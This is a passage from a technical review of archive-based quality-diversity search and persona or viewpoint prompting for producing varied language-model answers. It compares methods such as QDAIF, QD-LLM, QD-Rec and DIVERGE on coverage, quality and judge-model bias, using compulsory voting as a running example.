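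An archive search is worth running only if it finds better answers within the cells or reaches cells that the model misses when asked for them directly. QDAIF tests a hybrid in which GPT-4 rewrites a stored poem in a named genre and tone, and this scored about as well as targeted prompting. The case for searching is clearer outside text. Mouret and Clune cite a 2015 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did.

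### Choosing the axes

Each descriptor forms one axis of the grid, and the choice of axes determines which disagreements the search preserves. On the voting grid, the case for voluntary voting goes under "against" and "rights", and the case for fuller turnout goes under "for" and "consequences". The blank ballot, which makes discontent show up in the count, and the first-election rule, which is meant to form a habit, are both mixed positions that rest on consequences. Because these two share a cell, the program will discard one of them, and the set will lack one of the four stances even if all nine cells are full.

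QDAIF had a similar problem with stories about a spy and a politician. When the axis ran from a heroic spy to a heroic politician, the search filled every cell, but many stories neglected the character who wasn't the hero. Neither the axis nor the quality score measured the relationship between the two characters well, so the search didn't select for stories that preserved it.

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* suggests asking a language model which axes people would care about. Its experiments tested only part of this idea, adding a second axis halfway through a search. That search performed nearly as well as one that used both axes from the start, but the researchers had chosen both axes themselves, so the result doesn't show that a model would choose well. A model that keeps giving the same few answers may also keep suggesting the same few axes. For a contested question, someone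 who knows the debate should check the suggested axes, ideally by sorting a dozen real arguments into the grid and seeing which ones land in the same cell.

### What counts as a good answer

A search can rate robots by their speed, but for arguments about compulsory voting, the user has to define quality in a way that doesn't take sides, because people who disagree about the answer may also disagree about which arguments are good.

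To score opinions without taking sides, QDAIF had the judge check only whether a text was about liking or disliking vegetables and explained the preference. In one text stored near the middle of the scale from dislike to like, the writer claimed in the first sentence both to like and to dislike vegetables. The text scored 0.99 despite this contradiction, though a reader who wants a balanced view would learn nothing from it.

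A stricter score, such as how convincing an answer is, also reflects the judge's own leanings. The grid limits the effect because answers compete only within their cell. If a judge gives every argument for compulsory voting 0.9 and every argument against it 0.4, both sides stay in the grid, whereas a single ranking would drop the arguments against. Those arguments still count for less in the QD score.

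Bias within a cell does more harm. A judge that scores moderate language higher would replace a forceful defense of the right to abstain with one that concedes much of the argument, and after many rounds the cell would hold the mildest version of the view. A better standard might combine whether the answer states a clear position, gives a reason that supports it, gets its facts right and expresses the view in a way that people who hold it would accept as theirs.

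The search also puts any answer into an empty cell, however poor. In a test that sorted stories from poetic to formal, one cell at the poetic end held a list of phrases such as "a walk of memories, a walk of grace", with no spy or politician in it. Its quality score was 0.12, yet it counted towards coverage as much as a good story would. A minimum score would prevent this, but a high one would also exclude weak answers that could have led to better ones.

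### How the number of cells grows

Adding an axis would separate the blank ballot from the first-election rule, but each new axis multiplies the number of cells. The table is based on three values per axis and an equal chance of an answer landing in any cell.

| Axes | Cells | Average number of answers before every cell is full |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 25 |
| 3 | 27 | 105 |
| 4 | 81 | 403 |
| 5 | 243 | 1,476 |

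Real searches take longer, because some cells are much harder to reach than others and the first answer in a cell may not be good. In a large grid, most successful rounds fill empty cells, so the stored answers improve slowly. QDAIF's default settings use 2,000 rounds for a one-axis grid of 20 cells and 5,000 rounds for a two-axis grid of 100 cells.

Extra axes also create cells that make no sense. Suppose the third axis records whether the duty to vote applies at every election, at national elections only or at the first election only. Someone who opposes any duty to vote has no position on this, so 9 of the 27 cells cannot sensibly be filled. A search that fills all the others has a coverage of 67% unless the user removes the impossible cells from the count, as Mouret and Clune do in their definition. Worse, a model told to fill those nine cells may invent positions that nobody holds.

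A user can keep the grid manageable by starting with a few large cells and dividing them later. Mouret and Clune built a version of MAP-Elites that does this. On the voting question, a user could run the nine-cell grid first and split only the mixed cells, where the proposals differ most.

### Learned descriptors and evolved prompts

Some later methods let a program find the axes, so nobody has to name them. AURORA, for example, trains a neural network to compress each solution into a few numbers, which become the solution's position in the archive. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* objects that such methods have no information about which differences people find interesting. A program might sort answers by length before it sorted them by which side they take.

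*Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes QD-LLM, a method that combines learned and hand-picked descriptors. It converts each text into an embedding and compresses that to two numbers, using a map fitted beforehand to 1,000 reference texts. For creative writing, it adds scores for sentiment, formality and readability. Each cell in the archive has a central point, and a text belongs to the cell whose center is nearest. If a text lands far from every center and the archive has room, the program creates a new cell around it.

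These descriptors would need to change for contested questions, because sentiment, formality and readability would separate an angry, simple defense of voluntary voting from a calm, scholarly one even if both gave the same reason. If the 1,000 reference texts came from repeating the plain question, about 900 of them would defend voluntary voting, and most of the learned cell centers would probably lie among those. A user could replace the writing scores with labels for stance and reason, and draw the reference texts from real debates.

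QD-LLM also changes what the search varies. A language model converts each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers before processing it. QD-LLM puts eight extra lists in front of the question, and these don't have to correspond to real words. Each list has 4,096 numbers, so the search adjusts 32,768 numbers in total and leaves the model's own 70 billion or more unchanged. The archive stores each text together with the numbers that produced it.

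New texts come from changing those numbers in one of three ways:

- **Random changes.** The program adds a little noise to a parent's numbers and has the model write again.
- **Blending.** The program averages the numbers of two parents and asks the model to combine their texts.
- **Aimed changes.** The program tries eight small random nudges, observes how each one moves the text in the archive, and then steps towards a thinly filled region. This takes nine runs of the model just to find the direction.

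Aimed changes are useful when nobody can describe the missing kind of answer in words. Otherwise, it is simpler to ask for it in the prompt. QD-LLM needs direct access to the numbers that represent the prompt, so it works best with open-weight models. For commercial models, Guo and colleagues convert each evolved list of numbers to the nearest real token, which loses some precision.

In the basic loop, a mediocre answer with one lucky score can block better ones from its cell indefinitely, because judge models may score the same text differently each time. In QD-LLM, Guo and colleagues also address this problem by taking the median of three evaluations and regularly rescoring a tenth of the stored answers.

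### Comparing neighbors instead of filling cells

A program can also compare each new answer with the most similar ones in the archive, without using cells. *QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) uses this approach to recommend items from a fixed pool, such as companies to acquire or papers to read. Each entry in its archive pairs an item with a reason for choosing it. A viewpoint similarly pairs a stance with a main reason, and there are usually far more possible reasons than stances.

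In each round, the program chooses an item, favoring items with a high expected score and items unlike those already stored. A language model then writes a reason, with three stored entries as examples. It may adapt one of them, combine several or look for an angle they all miss. The new entry then goes through two checks:

1. A judge model sees the new entry beside its three nearest neighbors by embedding and decides whether it is novel. A novel entry goes straight into the archive.
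2. If the entry isn't novel, the judge compares it with the single nearest neighbor, without knowing which of the two is new. The better one stays and the program discards the other.

Mouret and Clune describe a weakness in older methods that relied on neighbors. Early in a run, when the archive is nearly empty, a solution's nearest neighbor may be a completely different kind of solution, so dissimilar solutions compete. The novelty check in QD-Rec reduces this risk because an entry that the judge considers new doesn't have to compete.

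The user no longer has to list the possible kinds of answer, which helps when nobody knows them all. But the size of the archive then depends on how the judge assesses novelty. After 1,000 rounds, the average archive held from 54 to 789 entries, depending on the subject and the model that wrote the reasons. Without a list of cells, there is also no built-in total for measuring coverage, so Ishida and colleagues applied a grid to the finished archives to compare them.

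The second check can fail for opinions. The judge may reject a new answer as a repeat of any of the three neighbors, but the answer always competes with the nearest one. Opposite opinions can have very similar embeddings, so a new defense of voluntary voting might repeat one stored answer but be closest to a defense of compulsory voting. If it won, the archive would hold the same view twice and lose the opposing one. This would not happen if the judge named the entry that the new answer repeats and the new answer competed with that entry instead.

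## What archive-based search gained over simpler prompting

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) was the first substantial test of archive search on opinions. It used the QDAIF method to generate opinions about eating vegetables and short stories about a spy and a politician. The method ran five times on each task, for 2,000 rounds with a different random seed each time, and ended with a higher QD score than the four simpler methods in the main comparison.

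Those methods also produced 2,000 texts per run. One showed the model the same three handwritten examples every time and asked for another text. A second shuffled the order of the examples. A third added every new text to a pool and drew its examples from there, and a fourth kept only the 100 highest-scoring texts in its pool. A judge model then sorted all the texts into the same cells that QDAIF used and counted only the best one in each. So even the fixed-prompt method produced a kind of archive, but it never used the stored texts in later prompts.

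QDAIF also did better than methods that pursue variety directly. One of these added a text to its pool only if the wording differed enough from the texts already there. It filled more cells than several of the simpler methods, but its QD scores were low. A stronger method accepted texts that the judge rated far from their neighbors on a scale such as romance to horror. A version of this method that also rejected low-quality texts came within QDAIF's range by the end of the hardest task, a grid of 100 cells for genre and ending. However, it improved more slowly at first and varied more between runs.

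### What human readers thought

Human readers saw almost no overall advantage for the search. Six raters, members of the research team and colleagues, read sets of five texts without knowing which method had produced them. Two raters scored each text from 1 to 5 and assigned it to one of three categories, such as positive, negative or neither. The human QD score is the sum of the average quality in each category a rater found, divided by 15, the highest possible total.

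| Task | Fixed prompt: human QD score | Fixed prompt: quality | QDAIF: human QD score | QDAIF: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions on vegetables | 1.00 | 5.0 | 0.62 | 3.2 |
| Stories, romance to horror | 0.65 | 3.4 | 0.77 | 3.7 |
| Stories, happy to tragic ending | 0.65 | 4.0 | 0.93 | 4.8 |
| Average | 0.767 | 4.13 | 0.772 | 3.90 |

The search did better than the fixed prompt on both story tasks but clearly worse on opinions, the task closest to a contested question. Its opinions repeated phrases such as "I would rather eat scrambled eggs". A variant that replaced one prompt example at a time, rather than all three, scored 0.74 on opinions, still well below the fixed prompt.

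The perfect score overstates how well the fixed prompt did, because its texts sometimes copied whole passages from the handwritten examples. Five texts per method are also too few to support firm conclusions. Shuffling the three examples lowered the score on opinions from 1.00 to 0.73 and raised it on the first story task from 0.65 to 0.86. These changes are about as large as the gaps between the two methods.

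The opinion task is weak evidence about viewpoints because its only axis ran from disliking to liking vegetables. Answers from someone who avoids vegetables because of the taste and someone who can't afford them would compete for the same cell. But the table suggests a simpler alternative to searching: write a prompt with a few contrasting examples, sample many answers, and sort them afterwards.

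### Asking for each kind of answer by name

The search beat simple prompts more clearly in the poetry experiment. GPT-4 wrote and judged 200 poems per run on a grid of five genres and five tones. Each of the 25 cells could score up to 10, so the highest possible QD score was 250.

| Method | QD score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 independent poems | 76 | 67 to 85 |
| 200 rewrites of one seed poem | 99 | 72 to 117 |
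| Archive search, rewriting stored poems | 130 | 118 to 145 |

Of the 54 points between the first and last rows, 23 came from the rewriting instruction alone. If the stored poems averaged about 8 points, as the published examples suggest, the three scores correspond to roughly 10, 12 and 16 filled cells. Even the search missed some kinds of poem, such as certain limericks. The rewriting prompt didn't list the grid's genres, so GPT-4 would write a limerick only by chance.

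The researchers then added a randomly chosen genre and tone to the rewriting prompt. The search now filled the grid easily, but so did targeted prompting, which asked for a poem of a random genre and tone without showing the model an earlier one. The two methods had about the same QD score over three runs each. This tie matters more to a prospective user than the search's advantage over independently generated poems, because anyone who can define the grid can also write the targeted prompts.

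Naming the cells in the prompt removes most of the difficulty that a search is meant to overcome. In the earlier example, the plain question produced the first-election rule in 1% of answers, and rewriting stored answers raised this to about 7%. A prompt that asks for the rule by name should produce it nearly every time. In the poetry test, 200 requests spread over 25 cells gave each cell eight attempts on average, and the chance of a given cell getting none was (24/25)²⁰⁰, or about 0.03%. The program also kept the best attempt in each cell, so targeted prompting selected for quality to some extent without any search.

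A search can still help when the model often fails to write the kind of text requested. When asked for limericks, GPT-4 sometimes wrote poems of several five-line verses and then classified them as hymns. With a version of GPT-4 from April 2023, targeted prompting left more cells empty than the search did and had a lower QD score. Stored answers might help by making each request more likely to succeed. For example, if a request lands in a difficult cell 5% of the time, eight requests have a 34% chance of filling it. If starting from a stored answer in a neighboring cell raised the rate to 20%, the chance would be 83%.

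Rewriting also lets a user carry material from one answer to another. The poems that QDAIF evolved kept images from the seed poem, such as its fields of green waves, while changing genre and tone. On compulsory voting, a model given both the right to abstain and the blank ballot might combine them into the new argument that compulsory attendance respects the right to abstain, because a voter can leave the ballot blank. A user who hadn't thought of this argument couldn't ask for it specifically. On a fixed grid, however, the archive keeps the new argument only if its cell is empty or it outscores the answer already there.

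*ELITEREPLAY* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) compared independent sampling with a search that targets specific approaches. The aim was to produce varied solutions as training material. A small open model wrote database queries for 1,000 questions, with 72 attempts per question under each method. The first eight attempts in the search were ordinary samples. Each later prompt named an approach, with priority given to approaches missing from the archive. The prompt also included a stored solution if there was one, preferably one that used a different approach. On questions where both methods produced at least two correct solutions, 66.2% of pairs from the search used different strategies, compared with 45.5% of pairs from independent sampling.

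The gain could come from naming the approach, showing a stored solution, or tracking what was missing. A user can name approaches and track gaps without rewriting anything, by checking which cells are still empty and asking for those again. Searching for database queries is also easier than searching for arguments, because a program can run each query and check the result.

### Results from later systems

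Guo and colleagues compared QD-LLM, which evolves the numbers placed in front of a prompt, with ordinary sampling and other searches. For creative writing, they used 300 story prompts, an archive of 512 cells and a budget of 500 for every method. The last column below shows the average quality of the stored texts, calculated as the QD score divided by coverage and scaled so that ordinary sampling equals 1.

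| Method | QD score | Coverage | Relative quality per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling (top-p of 0.95) | 36.4 | 26% | 1.00 |
| Diverse beam search | 38.2 | 28% | 0.97 |
| Sampling, then picking good and dissimilar texts | 40.1 | 31% | 0.92 |
| QDAIF | 44.8 | 37% | 0.86 |
| QD-LLM | 63.3 | 52% | 0.87 |

QD-LLM filled twice as many cells as ordinary sampling, but its average stored text was about 13% weaker, so its higher QD score came entirely from filling more cells. This is a reasonable trade for someone who wants range, although QD-LLM's cells don't separate viewpoints.

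An archive does not guarantee a gain. On programming problems, a plain version of MAP-Elites had a QD score of 13.8, slightly below the 14.2 of ordinary sampling. QDAIF reached 18.6 and QD-LLM 26.3. When Guo and colleagues stopped evolving the prompt's numbers, QD-LLM's score fell to 22.1. How a search produces new answers evidently matters as much as the archive that stores them.

The archives were also tested as training data. A small model fine-tuned on 500 programs from QD-LLM's archives solved 68.2% of held-out problems, compared with 63.0% after training on programs from QDAIF's. This measure is more convincing than a QD score because it doesn't depend on the cells. But the test compared one archive with another, so we don't know whether 500 ordinary samples would have done as well. It also used code, where several correct programs can solve the same problem, so it doesn't show whether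 a wider set of opinions is useful to readers.

Ishida and colleagues tested the effect of stored examples separately in QD-Rec, which recommends items and gives reasons for choosing them. In the simplest version, the model wrote each reason without seeing earlier ones. A second version showed it three entries from the archive. The full version also learned which items to try next, while the other two picked items at random. All three used the same rules for admitting entries. The table gives the average quality out of 10 with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the reasons, followed by the number of entries in the archive.

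| Recommendation | No stored examples | Three stored examples | Examples and learned choice of item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies for Disney to buy | 2.40 (85) | 2.51 (135) | 2.91 (214) |
| Companies for JPMorgan to buy | 2.88 (95) | 2.54 (108) | 3.04 (183) |
| Papers for an academic researcher | 4.96 (578) | 5.26 (690) | 5.32 (730) |
| Papers for a researcher at a startup | 6.21 (658) | 6.24 (737) | 6.24 (789) |
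| Customers for a 3D printer | 6.81 (96) | 6.73 (156) | 7.05 (164) |
| Customers for online courses | 6.47 (61) | 6.70 (72) | 6.89 (82) |

Showing the model stored examples enlarged every archive in the table but raised average quality in only four of the six cases. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, quality rose in two cases and fell in four, and two of the archives shrank. Stored examples thus seem to help a capable model find reasons that the judge rates as new, but their effect on quality is unpredictable. Choosing items well raised quality more consistently. On a contested question, the nearest equivalent would be choosing which stance to defend next.

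Ishida and colleagues also tested the search on children's books that readers had already rated. The average rating was between 4.08 and 4.19 stars out of 5 for all three versions, with either model. Readers had rated the books themselves, so this test can't show whether the reasons given for recommending them improved. Simple programs that balanced a book's match to the reader against its difference from books already chosen did worse on ratings than any version of the search. That comparison was uneven, because the search could learn from up to 1,000 of the reader's ratings and the simpler programs were given none.

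### When a search is scored by its own judge

In QDAIF's main comparison, the judge that guided the search also computed the final QD scores. A search can raise such a score by writing better texts or by finding texts that the judge overrates. A short calculation shows how large the second effect can be. Write the judge's score for an answer as

score = true quality + error

and suppose that quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, each with standard deviation σ. The highest-scoring of 100 answers then has an expected score about 3.5σ above the average, but its expected true quality is only 1.8σ above. Half of its apparent lead is error. The answer that is really the best would be about 2.5σ above the average.

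The simpler methods benefited from some of this error too, because the judge also picked their best text in each cell. But QDAIF also feeds high-scoring texts back into its prompts. Of the four simpler methods, only the one that kept the 100 highest-scoring texts did the same. If the judge overrates a certain phrase, texts with that phrase stay in the archive and the model writes more like them.

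In the human study from *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, human ratings rose with the judge's scores over most of the range, but the link disappeared for texts that the judge scored between 0.995 and 1. A long search does much of its final selection in that range because it keeps replacing stored texts with higher-scoring ones. The researchers suspect that some texts got their high scores from phrasings that the judge scored highly but readers didn't like.

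QD scores and human ratings also diverged in two other comparisons. When QDAIF started from texts the model had written instead of handwritten examples, its QD scores were somewhat lower, though the difference could have been due to chance, but the human QD score fell by half, from 0.77 to 0.38. When the model used to write stories was increased from 13 to 70 billion parameters, human quality ratings rose from 3.4 to 4.0, but the QD score did not improve.

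The axes cause a similar problem. A search is designed to fill the cells on which it will be scored, whereas a list prompt may produce variety that the grid doesn't record. For example, nine good reasons for and against compulsory voting could fall into only four of the nine cells in a grid of stance and basis. The list would then have 44% coverage, even though a reader might find all nine reasons distinct.

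Better evaluations use a measure that didn't guide the search. Moussa and colleagues let a language model label approaches during the search, but they compared the finished queries using a program that examined only their structure. A similar test for opinions could use a list of positions that people had compiled beforehand from a real debate. Readers could then count how many of those positions appeared in each set of opinions, without knowing which method had produced it. Guo and colleagues report one measure that didn't guide their search, the overlap in wording between texts, which fell from 0.56 with ordinary sampling to 0.28 with QD-LLM. That rules out simple repetition but doesn't show a wider range of views.

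### Judge models on contested questions

Judging opinions is also difficult because a model may favor one side. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected about 900 questions that divide people, from moral dilemmas to political controversies, each with two opposing stances. Five models were fairly neutral when they answered the questions themselves, with "debatable" as an option. They were much more likely to take a side when judging an argument for each stance, whether they saw both arguments together or scored them separately from 0 to 10.

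Radharapu and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair. Another copy of the model wrote each argument in up to 100 words, and a further copy checked that neither argument conceded to the other side. They also alternated which stance came first. But the result doesn't prove that judges are biased against particular stances. When GPT-4o judged one-word answers, it gave both sides very low scores and favored neither. Judges mainly weighed reasoning and presentation, so the model may have written a better case for one side. Either cause is a problem for an archive, because arguments on one side get lower scores and a user can't tell whether the writing or the judging caused the difference.

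*EVALUESTEER* (2025) tested reward models, which are trained to score answers as people would. These models systematically gave higher scores to answers that expressed secular and self-expressive values, the same lean that the five-country survey described earlier found in chatbots' own answers. A judge model with this lean would not correct the narrowness of the model that writes the answers. For instance, it might give too low a score to an argument that voting is a religious duty.

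A model's political lean on abstract questions may not carry over to concrete proposals. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire on 75 policies, and their answers agreed most with politicians on the left. But when nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, their votes were centrist and inconsistent across languages. Two of them voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative. These were the models' own votes, not their ratings of other people's arguments, but if models used as judges are similarly cautious, they may mark down any proposal for change, including the blank ballot and the first-election rule.

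*Poli-Bias* (2026) offers some reassuring evidence. It used Claude Opus 4.5 to look for favoritism in pairs of answers about international conflicts. A judge from another company ranked the tested models consistently with Claude, and hiding the countries' names had little effect on the scores. But Claude only had to check for specific kinds of inconsistency and support its scores with quotations, which leaves less room for opinion than judging how convincing an argument is.

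Some non-political biases also affect which answers survive. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* summarizes earlier findings that judges favor answers shown in certain positions, longer answers and their own output.

One test cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases and found that even strong judges, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were still highly susceptible to several of them. If a judge prefers longer arguments, padded ones would gradually replace concise ones in an archive. A word limit like the one in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* would help prevent this.

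Scores can also shift when the judge's instructions change. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that adding one sample answer to a judge's prompt changed its scores for unrelated answers. Archive search depends on comparing scores from different rounds, so a user who changes the judge's prompt partway through needs to rescore the whole archive.

A judge that assigns descriptors can put answers in the wrong cell. *PoliticsBench* (2026) gave three judge models a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced answer. On a scale where positive numbers mean left, the average scores were 50, −62 and 16. The judges told the two sides apart but placed the balanced answer somewhat to the left. QDAIF's researchers suggest using several judges so that their errors cancel out, but these three gave the balanced answer almost the same score, so averaging did not remove the lean.

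People find such labels difficult too. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025), human raters agreed only 64% of the time on whether a political document leaned left, right or center. QDAIF's two raters agreed on a text's category 73% of the time, and the judge agreed with a given rater just as often. When both raters chose the same clear category, such as positive or negative, the judge matched them 95% of the time. Most of the disagreement is therefore about texts in the middle of the scale, where an archive on compulsory voting would store the compromise positions.

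### Lists and personas remain untested

There appears to be no published test of archive search against list or persona prompts on contested questions. QDAIF was tested against prompts with examples, other searches and targeted prompting. Guo and colleagues compared QD-LLM with sampling methods and other evolutionary searches, and Ishida and colleagues mostly compared QD-Rec with simpler versions of itself.

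Several of the gains from archive-based search are measured against independent sampling, which list prompts also beat by a wide margin. On poems, the search's QD score was 1.7 times that of independent sampling. On advice and opinions, list prompting roughly tripled GPT-4o's number of distinct replies out of five. The tasks and measures are too different for these two ratios to show which method is better.

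The nearest comparison is in *One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched for a varied set of system prompts instead of storing finished answers. They tested this method on creative and mathematical tasks with three open models, against methods that included min-p, verbalized sampling and asking again in the same conversation. Their method had the best combined score for quality, diversity and novelty in 8 of 12 combinations of model and task, and no other method led in more than two. On a scale from 1 to 5, average diversity rose from 1.92 with ordinary sampling to 3.43 with their method, while quality fell from 3.72 to 3.30.

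The combined score suits creative work better than contested questions. Chen and colleagues define novelty as distance from the answers a base model usually gives, so ordinary sampling got the minimum novelty score of 1.00. Someone who wants every serious position on compulsory voting also needs the usual answer, but a usual answer such as a defense of voluntary voting would score badly on novelty even if the model argued it well.

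## Searching over personas and viewpoints instead of finished answers

An answer that defends casting a blank ballot doesn't help with a question about inheritance tax, but the instruction that produced it may work for both questions. Some methods therefore search over personas, viewpoints or other parts of the prompt, then use ordinary model calls to generate the answers. These methods fall between using a plain prompt and building a full archive of answers.

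| Design | What the program stores | What it varies | What it selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved persona writer | Programs that write sets of personas | The code of those programs | Programs whose personas give the most widely spread answers |
| Viewpoint memory | Short labels for the viewpoints covered so far | The viewpoint it requests next | Nothing, since it keeps every answer |
| Stratified prompting | A way of dividing up the possible answers | The part of the division named in each prompt | Nothing |
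| Prompt archive | The best prompt found for each kind of behavior | The wording of stored prompts | The better of two prompts in the same cell |

### Evolving a program that writes personas

In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) searched for a program that could write a varied set of personas on any subject. The program receives a description of the setting, the number of personas wanted, and the axes on which people might differ. For compulsory voting, the axes might be trust in government and sense of civic duty.

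The program works in two stages. First, a language model writes a short description of each person in turn, including where that person stands on each axis. The earlier descriptions stay in the model's context, as in list prompting. Separate calls then expand all the descriptions into full personas in parallel. The first stage determines how varied the set is, and the second mainly saves time.

To improve the program, Paglieri and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves code. AlphaEvolve started from three versions of the program, one of which spread people evenly along the axes before describing them. Over 500 iterations, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote stored programs using prompts that suggested changes, such as asking for people with internal contradictions.

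Each new program wrote 25 personas for every questionnaire in a batch. A smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, then answered the questions as each persona, on a five-point scale. Averaging the answers on each axis turned a persona into a point in a space of usually two or three dimensions. Six measures recorded how well the 25 points filled that space:

- the share of the space that lies close to at least one point (coverage)
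- the volume of the smallest convex shape that encloses all the points
- the average distance between points
- the distance between the two closest points
- the size of the largest gap
- the difference between the points' distribution and an even spread

Using several measures prevents a program from scoring well by exploiting only one. For example, a program could maximize the enclosed volume by writing a few extreme personas and none in between.

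The search ran ten populations of programs in parallel. Each population kept its best program on each measure, so the search stored up to 60 programs at a time. About every 100 iterations, it replaced the weakest populations with copies from the strongest. The 60 places resemble the cells of an archive but don't represent kinds of viewpoint. The search used variety as the score for deciding which programs survived, whereas an answer archive uses it to decide where each answer goes.

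Paglieri and colleagues then tried the best program on ten new questionnaires, on subjects from climate anxiety in coastal Australia to trust during the Salem witch trials. They separately compared the answers of 100 personas from each source to the Big Five personality questionnaire with those of 1,000 real people.

| Source of personas | Coverage on new questionnaires | Share of real people's range covered (Big Five) |
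|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 0.82 | 62.9% |
| Nemotron Personas, a dataset based on US demographics | 0.73 | 51.5% |
| Diversity prompt written by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.65 | 54.1% |
| Life stories built from formative memories | 0.49 | 44.0% |
| A name and nothing else | 0.44 | 28.1% |

The size of the lead is uncertain because there were only ten questionnaires. On the questionnaires used during the search, the evolved program's coverage was 0.72, only slightly higher than the 0.68 for Claude's prompt, and the Nemotron sample's was 0.56. In a test with 100 personas per questionnaire, coverage was 0.59 for the evolved program, 0.52 for Claude's prompt and 0.31 for the Nemotron sample. The Nemotron sample's 0.31 is hard to interpret because its average distance between personas also fell, from 2.56 to 0.90. That average shouldn't depend on how many personas are drawn at random from a fixed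 dataset, so something besides the number of personas probably changed.

The search seemed to produce few impossible people, even though it rewarded spread. Three judge models rated between 93.0% and 99.2% of 1,000 evolved personas as realistic. Those they rejected were mostly odd combinations, such as a medical student with the financial skills of a hedge fund manager. On the Big Five questionnaire, 98% of the evolved personas fell within the range of real answers. They also came closest to the real distribution, with a divergence of 0.99, compared with 2.16 for Claude's prompt and 3.00 for the Nemotron sample (0 would be a perfect match). But they missed over a third of the human range, and a match on personality does not guarantee a match on political views.

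The main weakness is that the search and most of the tests rely on simulated questionnaire answers. The same model writes the personas and answers as them, and the program is told which axes the questionnaire measures. Some personas even state their own scores. The description of a former union electrician includes the line "My AGI Threat Appraisal is sky-high at 0.91", and the questionnaire then measures how threatened he feels by artificial general intelligence. A wide spread of answers therefore partly shows that the model follows such instructions. Nemotron's personas were written without these axes, which puts that dataset at a disadvantage.

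As with the opinions about vegetables, a position on a scale doesn't show the reason behind it. Two personas who oppose compulsory voting equally strongly but for different reasons would have the same position, so nothing in the search would favor keeping both.

Paglieri and colleagues also had personas tell jokes and argue after a car crash. Personas from the simpler methods stayed polite even when a distracted driver had badly damaged their car, while the evolved ones showed a range of tempers. In one exchange, one driver threatened legal action and the other mocked him as someone who probably alphabetized his stamp collection. So the personas changed more than questionnaire answers, though the crash scenario gives little evidence of whether they would produce new arguments on a policy.

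The finished program also worked with other models, reaching a coverage of 0.75 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 0.81 with Qwen 3.5 27B. The search took about 25 million calls to Gemma, but using the program on a new subject doesn't require repeating the search.

### Evolving the personas directly

Moon and colleagues got their most varied answers from personas evolved by searching over the persona descriptions themselves. Their program picks stored personas that have few close neighbors, and a model rewrites these using feedback on how isolated they are. The program adds a new persona to the pool if it is valid and isolated enough, and removes near-duplicates. Finally, it selects the five personas that are farthest apart.

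Because this search doesn't use answers, the same five personas can be used for any task. On open-ended chatbot requests, the average similarity between answers fell from 0.946 without personas to 0.864 with random personas and 0.798 with the evolved ones. When the task was to find unusual uses for everyday objects, answers from the evolved personas scored 26% higher on originality and 5% lower on usefulness than answers from the plain prompt.

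Such personas are outliers by design. Only 0.2% of the personas in the original pool were close to the five evolved ones. On a contested question, the evolved personas might supply unusual arguments and miss common ones, so adding a few ordinary personas would be sensible.

### Keeping a list of viewpoints already covered

Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026), in *DIVERGE*, search over viewpoints instead of speakers. Their method combines a running list of viewpoints with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the question. It works as follows:

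1. The program searches the web for the original question, and the model writes a first answer from the results.
2. The model summarizes the viewpoints in that answer as short labels, each with a one-sentence description.
3. Given the question and the list of labels, the model names one relevant viewpoint that is missing.
4. The model writes a search query for the new viewpoint. The program ranks the results by relevance and marks down those that resemble earlier results or one another.
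5. The model answers the question from the new viewpoint, using the results, and then revises the answer so that it still addresses the original question.
6. The program adds the new viewpoint to the list and returns to step 3 until it has enough answers.

For a question about compulsory voting, the first answer might yield the labels "right to abstain" and "fuller turnout". The model could then propose "visible discontent", search for figures on blank ballots in countries with compulsory voting, and argue for compulsory attendance at the polls.

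DIVERGE resembles iterative prompting, except that the model chooses a new viewpoint before it writes and compares short labels instead of long answers. Unlike an archive search, DIVERGE never checks whether an answer is new or better than an earlier one, so weak answers stay in the set.

Hu and colleagues compared DIVERGE with simpler prompts on 100 questions from each of two datasets, collecting ten answers per question. The datasets were a set of everyday chatbot requests and IssueBench, which contains requests to write about political and social issues. A judge model rated quality on a five-level scale.

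Hu and colleagues measured variety with a score they call coverage diversity. A model extracted from each answer the claims that could stand alone as answers to the question. A program then counted the claims that were not close in meaning to one already counted, and divided that number by the total number of claims. The score measures how little the claims repeat one another, not what share of all possible viewpoints they cover. The table gives the results on IssueBench, with the share of distinct claims first and quality second.

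| Method | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | 0.43, 4.92 | 0.46, 4.85 | 0.48, 4.52 | 0.29, 4.29 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.58, 4.92 | 0.45, 4.90 | 0.50, 4.38 | 0.66, 4.54 |
| List prompting | 0.76, 4.62 | 0.86, 4.47 | 0.88, 3.77 | 0.88, 3.32 |
| Verbalized sampling | 0.77, 4.80 | 0.84, 4.49 | 0.87, 4.05 | 0.88, 3.32 |
| DIVERGE | 0.75, 4.85 | 0.85, 4.80 | 0.86, 4.50 | 0.79, 4.45 |

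DIVERGE's advantage depends on the model. With GPT-5.1, verbalized sampling does about as well as DIVERGE, with slightly more distinct claims (0.773 compared with 0.751) and slightly lower quality (4.80 compared with 4.85). With Qwen3-235B, verbalized sampling cuts quality from 4.29 to 3.32, while DIVERGE raises it to 4.45. The two open models, in the right-hand columns, lose the most quality when they write all ten answers in one reply.

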